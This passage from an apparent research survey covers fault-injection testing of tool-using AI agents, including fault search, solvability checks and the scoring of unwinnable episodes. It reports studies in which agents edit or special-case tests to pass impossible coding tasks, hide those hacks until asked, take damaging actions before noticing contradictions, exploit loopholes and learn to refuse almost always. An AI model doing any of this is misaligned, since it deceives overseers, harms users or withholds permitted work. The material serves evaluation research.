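A solvability check stops the search from reporting impossible episodes, but doesn't help it find revealing ones. For faults that disable tools, the search can meet both aims by requiring the faults to block every route the agent has been seen to use and leave at least one other route open.

A *route* is a set of tools that is enough to complete the task. A fault set cuts a route if it disables any tool in it. The payment task has two routes, A–G and B–G. Suppose the agent has never tried B, so the tester has seen only A–G.

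| Tools lost | Cuts A–G? | Leaves a route open? | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes, B–G | Yes |
| B | No | Yes, A–G | No |
| A and B | Yes | No | No |
| G | Yes | No | No |

Losing A is therefore the outage to test. If the agent keeps calling A until it runs out of calls, the search has found a real weakness. If it switches to B and pays, the tester adds B–G to the routes seen. The adversary can then cut both routes only by removing G or both archives. Either choice would leave no route open, so there are no more outages to try, and the agent has shown that it can use both routes.

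Molly also looks for faults that break every known support, but it has no counterpart to the second half of the condition. When no such faults are left, it certifies the program, which is justified because the program is deterministic. An agent usually isn't deterministic, so it may use B once and ignore it the next time, or fetch the right invoice and then pay twice after a timeout. Running out of outages to try therefore doesn't certify the agent, and the tester still has to try timeouts and other faults that leave the routes intact.

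Zhu and colleagues' fault injector comes closest to applying this condition in published work. It breaks whichever substitute the agent calls first in the current run, so even an agent that has already shown it can use both archives has to switch again in every run. Repeating the test is useful when the agent's behaviour varies between runs.

The tester may miss a route that the agent rarely uses. If the agent tries B in 5 percent of runs without faults, there is about a 36 percent chance that it never tries B in 20 such runs. Missing B does little harm, because losing A is still a fair test.

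### The search as a procedure

The checks fit together as follows. The numbers of runs are only examples.

```
routes_seen = routes the agent uses in several runs without faults

for budget = 1 up to the failure model's limit:

    # 1. Propose
    candidates = all fault sets with this many faults,
                 starting with those that cut every route in routes_seen

    for each fault set F in candidates:

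        # 2. Check admissibility
        if F breaks the failure model: skip F

        # 3. Check solvability
        if the planner proves that no route is open: skip F
        if neither the script nor the stronger model wins reliably under F:
            set F aside as unresolved and go to the next fault set

        # 4. Score
        run the agent 5 times under F
        score of F = share of runs that the agent fails
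        add any new routes to routes_seen

    # 5. Confirm by rerunning
    for each fault set F with a high score:
        run the agent 20 more times under F
        report F if the agent still fails often

    # 6. Raise the budget and repeat
```

The score can be a simple failure rate, since step 3 has already set aside episodes that no solver could win. Pass-rate filters designed for training don't suit this step. *SCALECUA* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, drops tasks with a pass rate outside a range such as 0.1 to 0.9. In a fault search, that filter would discard the episodes that the agent always fails.

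The extra runs in step 5 are necessary because a search through many fault sets will find some that look harmful only by chance. If an agent wins 80 percent of its runs under every fault set, it will still lose at least four of five runs about 0.7 percent of the time. Among 211 fault sets, one or two would therefore look like serious weaknesses, and 20 fresh runs would usually show that they are not.

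The faults have to stay the same in the reruns while the agent's randomness varies. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) generates its faults from a seed that depends on the task, the trial and the step, among other things, so researchers can reproduce them. The tester also has to confirm that the fault took effect, because otherwise it didn't cause the agent's failure. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, the fault never fired in 118 of 2,100 runs because the agent didn't make the call that would have triggered it. A fault that shortens a tool's reply fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them.

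Every step has a published precedent, but the combination is a proposal that none of the works in the table has tested.

| Step | Published practice | What the proposal adds |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Molly looks for faults that break every known support | At least one route must stay open |
| Check admissibility | Molly builds its three limits into the search | Separate limits for each tool |
| Check solvability | He and colleagues require a recorded run under the fault, and Gandhi and colleagues use repeated attempts | The solver has to win the whole task reliably, under the faults and without the fault list |
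| Score | Rutherford and colleagues use the failure rate on levels known to be solvable | The same score for injected tool faults |
| Confirm | Molly reruns the program with the faults it has chosen | Many fresh runs, because agents behave randomly |
| Raise the budget | Molly's sweep raises its limits step by step | An upper limit set by what the task can survive |

### What the search costs

Suppose the adversary can inject any combination of 20 possible faults. Without a budget, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, fault sets. A budget of two faults leaves 211: one empty set, 20 single faults and 190 pairs. A budget of three leaves 1,351, and a budget of four leaves 6,196.

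If the tester runs the agent five times per fault set and each run takes a minute, testing 211 fault sets would take about 18 hours, and testing all 1,048,576 would take about ten years.

Varying when faults start makes the search larger still. If each of the 20 faults can start on any of 12 calls, there are 240 possible faults, and a budget of two allows 28,921 fault sets. Many of these make no difference to the agent. For example, if A starts failing on call 9, it can't hurt an agent that fetched the invoice on call 1. The tester can skip such cases by looking at when the agent calls each tool.

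The solvability check can take more compute than the test itself. With 32 attempts for each of 211 fault sets, a stronger model needs 6,752 runs, compared with 1,055 for the agent. It makes sense to try the script first and use the stronger model only for fault sets under which the agent often fails. This moves the stronger model's runs from step 3 to after step 4, but it doesn't change which weaknesses the search reports, because the search reports only episodes that the agent often fails.

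### What gets past each check

The next table shows six episodes that a badly written failure model might allow. The replay uses a sequence chosen for the episode. The script queries A first and switches between the archives after each error. Its flaw is that it stops after five errors. The planner's list of dependencies omits B's login. The stronger model gets 32 attempts and, as in the rule Gandhi and colleagues used, has to win only once.

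| Episode | Replay | Script | Planner | Stronger model | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A down | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Yes |
| A and B down | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | No |
| A down, B needs a login from A | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | No |
| A down, B times out until call 9 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Probably accepts | Yes |
| Contradictory invoices, A's is true | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | No |
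| A and B down, amount left in a test file | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | May accept | No |

In the fourth row, the flawed script rejects a fair episode. A tester who relied on that script alone would miss that the agent also gives up too early.

The contradictory invoices pass all four checks. The script succeeds because it happens to use A's invoice, which is correct. To catch this, the tester has to run the same script on the matching episode, in which B's invoice is correct and the script pays the wrong amount. Requiring the stronger model to win reliably would also help, unless it happens to use A's invoice every time.

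In the last row, no intended route is open, so the only way to win is through a loophole. Someone has left a file with the invoice amount where the agent can read it, and a resourceful solver finds it. The payment is correct, so the success test passes.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* shows how much the available routes around a fault can affect success. In some runs, the operating system refused to open a file that the agent needed. The researchers had designed another way to complete every task, but agents reached the correct answer in only 6.6 percent of these runs. The researchers normally blocked agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this block, the share of correct answers rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 0 to 4.2 percent for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

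If DeepSeek-V4 served as the reference solver with the block lifted, these episodes would look easy to win. Whether its method should count depends on what the agent is allowed to do. It is reasonable for an agent to fix a wrong setting on its own files, but companies often restrict access deliberately, and an agent that removes such a restriction has broken a rule. The solver should therefore have the same permissions as the agent under test.

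Two published precautions can catch some loopholes. To catch tests that pass without any work, Gandhi and colleagues confirm that their success tests fail before anyone has worked on the task. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a language model's developers filtered several million training tasks down to nearly one million, and it lists an observed successful hack as one measure of task quality. To notice a hack, the tester has to look at how the solver won. In the payment task, the tester can check the solver's calls and accept a win only if the solver fetched the invoice from A or B before paying.

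## What to do with episodes that cannot be won

A careful search will still find episodes that no agent can win, such as a payment task in which both archives are lost. The tester can discard them or use them for a different purpose.

The argument for discarding unwinnable episodes is that they waste runs, give no training signal and produce false evidence of weakness. A benchmark's unsolved tasks can include defective tasks as well as hard ones. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 command-line tasks that no agent had solved. Only 78 had a working reference solution and no visible defect in the setup, which made them candidates for real unsolved problems. The other 47 needed repair, exclusion or more evidence.

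A reason to keep some unwinnable episodes, clearly labelled, is that deployed agents will meet impossible tasks, such as taking a payment when the payment gateway is down all day. The agent should then stop, report truthfully what it has and hasn't done, and leave no damage behind. Winnable episodes give little evidence of whether an agent will do this.

### Coding tests that contradict the specification

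The best-known evidence comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which takes tasks from two coding benchmarks and alters the automatic tests to contradict the written specification. The *one-off* version changes the expected result of a single test, so a function that should return 4 has to return 5. The *conflicting* version adds a copy of a test with a different expected result, so the function has to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. *ImpossibleBench* tells agents to put the specification first. An agent can pass only by violating it, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

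On one-off tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, the cheating rate was 76 percent for GPT-5, 70 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 48 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39 percent for o3. Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that detected the altered test, or that counted its own calls so it could return a different result when given the same input a second time.

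Cheating rates depend heavily on the task and the instructions. GPT-5 cheated on 2.9 percent of one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles. On the conflicting puzzles, it cheated 92 percent of the time with the loosest prompt and 1 percent of the time with a prompt that told it to stop and explain any flawed test.

Agents also cheated less when they had an accepted way to give up. In the main experiments, agents got feedback and another attempt after a failed submission. Zhong and colleagues then let them end the run by flagging the task for a human. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Some apparent dishonesty may therefore come from tests that don't let the agent give up.

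All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a small independent study, ran the puzzles on three newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7 percent), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8 percent) and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7 percent). None of the three passed a conflicting task. Ghosh examined 55 cheats, and in all of them the model admitted the special case when asked for a final report. Sonnet and Opus produced 52 of the 55 and had not mentioned the special case in any of them before being asked. A tester who wants to know whether an agent reports truthfully should therefore ask for a report in every episode.

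### Tasks with missing tools or information

Other studies come closer to fault injection. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed tools that every successful run of a task had used, then told agents to stop if a task had become impossible. GPT-5.5 wrongly carried on in 23.5 percent of cases, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, did so in 73.9 percent.

In *HERA*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built 60 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request, but a change to the environment makes one infeasible. The table shows some of the 20 models they tested.

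| Model | Stopped on the infeasible task | Right on both tasks in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.3% | 66.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.0% | 38.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.7% | 3.3% |

Telling an agent to be careful can simply make it give up more often. With GPT-5.6 Luna, adding an instruction about abstaining raised correct stops from 61.7 to 68.3 percent but lowered completion of feasible tasks from 68.3 to 63.3 percent. Luo and colleagues improved both measures by repeatedly revising the software around the model, including its prompts and its checks before important actions. Correct stops rose to 83.3 percent and completion to 76.7 percent.

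The kind of problem matters too. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 similar pairs. The models did best when a needed tool was missing and worst when two sources disagreed. When sources disagreed, the models got both tasks right in only 28 percent of pairs on average. In the payment task, we should therefore expect more agents to stop when both archives are down than when the archives return contradictory invoices.

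Some agents noticed the problem only after doing damage. In one AgentAbstain task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. The final balance would have looked fine, so the tester has to inspect the calls as well as the outcome. *The Troy Moment* (2026), which uses seven ImpossibleBench tasks, judges agents by their tool calls and the state of protected files rather than by what the agents report.

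### Counting an accurate report as success

A tester can make an unwinnable episode winnable by changing what counts as success. If A and B are both down, no agent can pay the invoice. But an agent can try both, send no payment, and report that the invoice is unpaid because neither source responded. If this counts as success, a policy can win without knowing the faults in advance. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses a similar standard, in which the correct response to an infeasible task is to abstain and identify what blocks it.

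The agent only has to report what it knows and what it is unsure of, not prove that the task is impossible. Suppose G receives the payment request and then stops answering for the rest of the run. Reporting either "paid" or "not paid" would be a guess. Instead, the agent should report that it sent the request and received no confirmation, and that someone should check before paying again. With the two contradictory invoices, the agent should report both amounts and pay neither.

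A truthful report alone is too weak a condition for passing. An agent that calls A once, gets an error and truthfully reports that it has paid nothing would pass without trying B, just as a program can pass Molly's broadcast test by never delivering a message. The tester should therefore also require the agent to try the available substitutes before giving up.

### When does giving up pay?

Suppose a correct payment earns 1, a failed attempt earns 0, and a report of failure earns r in any episode. If the agent must choose between trying and reporting, it earns more by reporting whenever its chance of success is below r. With r = 0.5, an agent that would succeed in 40 percent of its runs when A is down earns more by reporting failure every time without trying.

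The tester can reduce this incentive by rewarding a report only in episodes certified unsolvable. Let q be the agent's belief that the episode is unsolvable, and p its chance of success if the episode is solvable. A report then earns qr on average, and an attempt earns (1 − q)p. The agent should report when

qr > (1 − q)p, or equivalently q > p/(p + r).

With p = r = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. If r stays at 0.5, a more capable agent with p = 0.9 should report only when q exceeds 0.64, while a weak one with p = 0.2 should report when q exceeds 0.29. An agent that is certain an episode is solvable expects no reward for reporting, however large r is.

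For example, suppose G is permanently down in 10 percent of episodes and otherwise times out on half of all calls. The agent has one action left, which it can use either to retry the payment or to report failure. If G isn't permanently down, the retry works half the time, so p = 0.5. With r = 0.5, the agent should report once q exceeds 0.5. After three timeouts,

q = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5³) ≈ 0.47,

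so the agent should retry. After four timeouts, q is 0.64 and it should report. If writing the report didn't use up an action, the agent could retry first and report afterwards, so a tester should leave room for a report outside the call limit.

That doesn't help when an attempt can't be undone. With the contradictory invoices, a guess pays the right amount half the time, even though the tester has certified that no policy can win reliably. The formula doesn't apply here because it assumes that an attempt in an unsolvable episode always fails. To make an honest report worthwhile, r has to be above 0.5, or a wrong payment has to carry a penalty. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a study of futile reasoning, takes the second approach, giving 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1, answering scores better than refusing on average only when the model is right more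 than half the time.

### Training agents to stop

Another 2026 paper on dynamic abstention, with the same main title, *Knowing When to Quit*, gives a fixed reward for abstaining and uses its size to control how often a model gives up. The right size can be very hard to find. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained a search agent with a refusal reward of only 0.05, and the agent learned to refuse 99.9 percent of the time.

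*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this collapse in mazes. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, retreating to a safe square earned c, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. Every maze was solvable, but the safe square was much easier to reach. With c = 0.1, the agent almost stopped using the safe square. With c = 0.2, it still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving. At every tested value from 0.3 upwards, it quickly learned to retreat every time.

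The incentive above explains much of this. An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal, so it earns more reward on average by retreating. The more it retreats, the less it practises, and its chance of success never rises above c. Arora and colleagues also prove that the training signal shrinks towards zero as the agent comes to choose one outcome almost every time, which makes the habit hard to reverse.

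Their remedy is to maximise

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error),

where "no error" includes both success and retreat. The logarithm makes a rare success count for more. Suppose that in 16 attempts the agent reaches the goal once and retreats 15 times, with c = 0.4. The ordinary reward gives the success 2.5 times the weight of a retreat. Under the new objective, ignoring a small smoothing constant, it gets 0.6 + 0.4/16 = 0.625, compared with 0.4/16 = 0.025 for each retreat, or 25 times the weight. If all 16 attempts end in retreat, though, they all get the same weight and the agent learns nothing from them.

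On AIME, a mathematics competition, a language model trained this way gave wrong answers 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 79.1 percent after ordinary training. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. So a model can learn to give up selectively, at least on mathematics problems. An agent under injected faults also has to find out whether its tools will recover, and the AIME result is little evidence that a model can learn to do this.

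A different problem is that a model may refuse too rarely to learn from its refusals. The study of futile reasoning addresses this by copying each failed attempt, changing the copy's ending to a refusal, and training the model on both versions. If used on recoverable faults, this method could teach an agent to give up on episodes it should have learned to win.

### What a wrong label does

Suppose the tester labels a winnable episode unsolvable, such as the one where A is down and B times out until call 9. An agent that quits after five errors gets credit for its report. A tester who treats every win on an "unsolvable" episode as cheating will wrongly accuse a patient agent that pays on call 11.

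The opposite mistake is to label an unwinnable episode solvable. An agent that honestly reports it can't complete the task then gets no reward, and its report counts as a weakness. In training, the agent learns that it may as well guess or cheat, because stopping is never rewarded.

Both mistakes shift the threshold for giving up. If p = r = 0.5 again and the tester mislabels 20 percent of the unsolvable episodes as solvable, a report earns 0.4q on average, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.56. If the tester instead mislabels 20 percent of the solvable episodes as unsolvable and gives no credit for winning them, the threshold falls to 0.375. In this example, mislabeling solvable episodes distorts the agent's incentive more than mislabeling unsolvable ones.

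Testers can also easily excuse losses in winnable episodes by mistake, because most episodes in a well-designed search are winnable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 episodes are unwinnable and the reference solver fails on 5 percent of the other 950. If the tester labels every episode the solver can't win as unwinnable, about 48 of the 98 labels are wrong. The tester should therefore use this label only for episodes proved unwinnable, for example by a planner, and leave the solver's other failures unresolved.

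Published benchmarks have had to deal with such errors. Zhong and colleagues ran their altered SWE-bench tests on both the original solution and the unrepaired program, and removed the changes where either one passed. This removed 8.8 percent of the one-off changes and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. Cheng and colleagues had people check 283 of their supposedly infeasible tasks, and just over 94 percent were infeasible. Their method can go wrong when all the successful runs miss the same substitute. If every recorded run of the payment task had used A, the method would remove A along with G. Removing A alone would leave the task winnable through B.

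### Why the scores should stay separate

Adding wins and honest reports into one score hides what an agent can do. If 40 of 100 episodes are unwinnable, an agent that tries every substitute once and then gives up could score 40 without paying any invoices.

AgentAbstain pairs each feasible task with one where the agent should abstain, and counts the pair only if the agent handles both correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25 percent. This score can still hide large differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same, at 59.5 and 59.4 percent, but Gemini acted correctly on 90.5 percent of the feasible tasks and abstained correctly on 65.4 percent of the others, while Opus managed 76.5 and 79.0 percent. Liu and colleagues also report these rates separately, which helps in choosing between models. A company that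 can easily correct a wrong action might prefer Gemini, while one that can't might prefer Opus.

The main score should cover only episodes that a reference solver can win reliably. The tester can put episodes it has proved unwinnable into a second set and score them by the share of runs that end with an accurate report and no damage. Unresolved episodes should count toward neither score. Each unwinnable episode should also have a winnable partner that looks the same at first. For example, the tester can pair the loss of both archives, A and B, with the loss of A alone. An agent that calls A first gets the same error in both episodes and has to try B to find out whether to pay or report.
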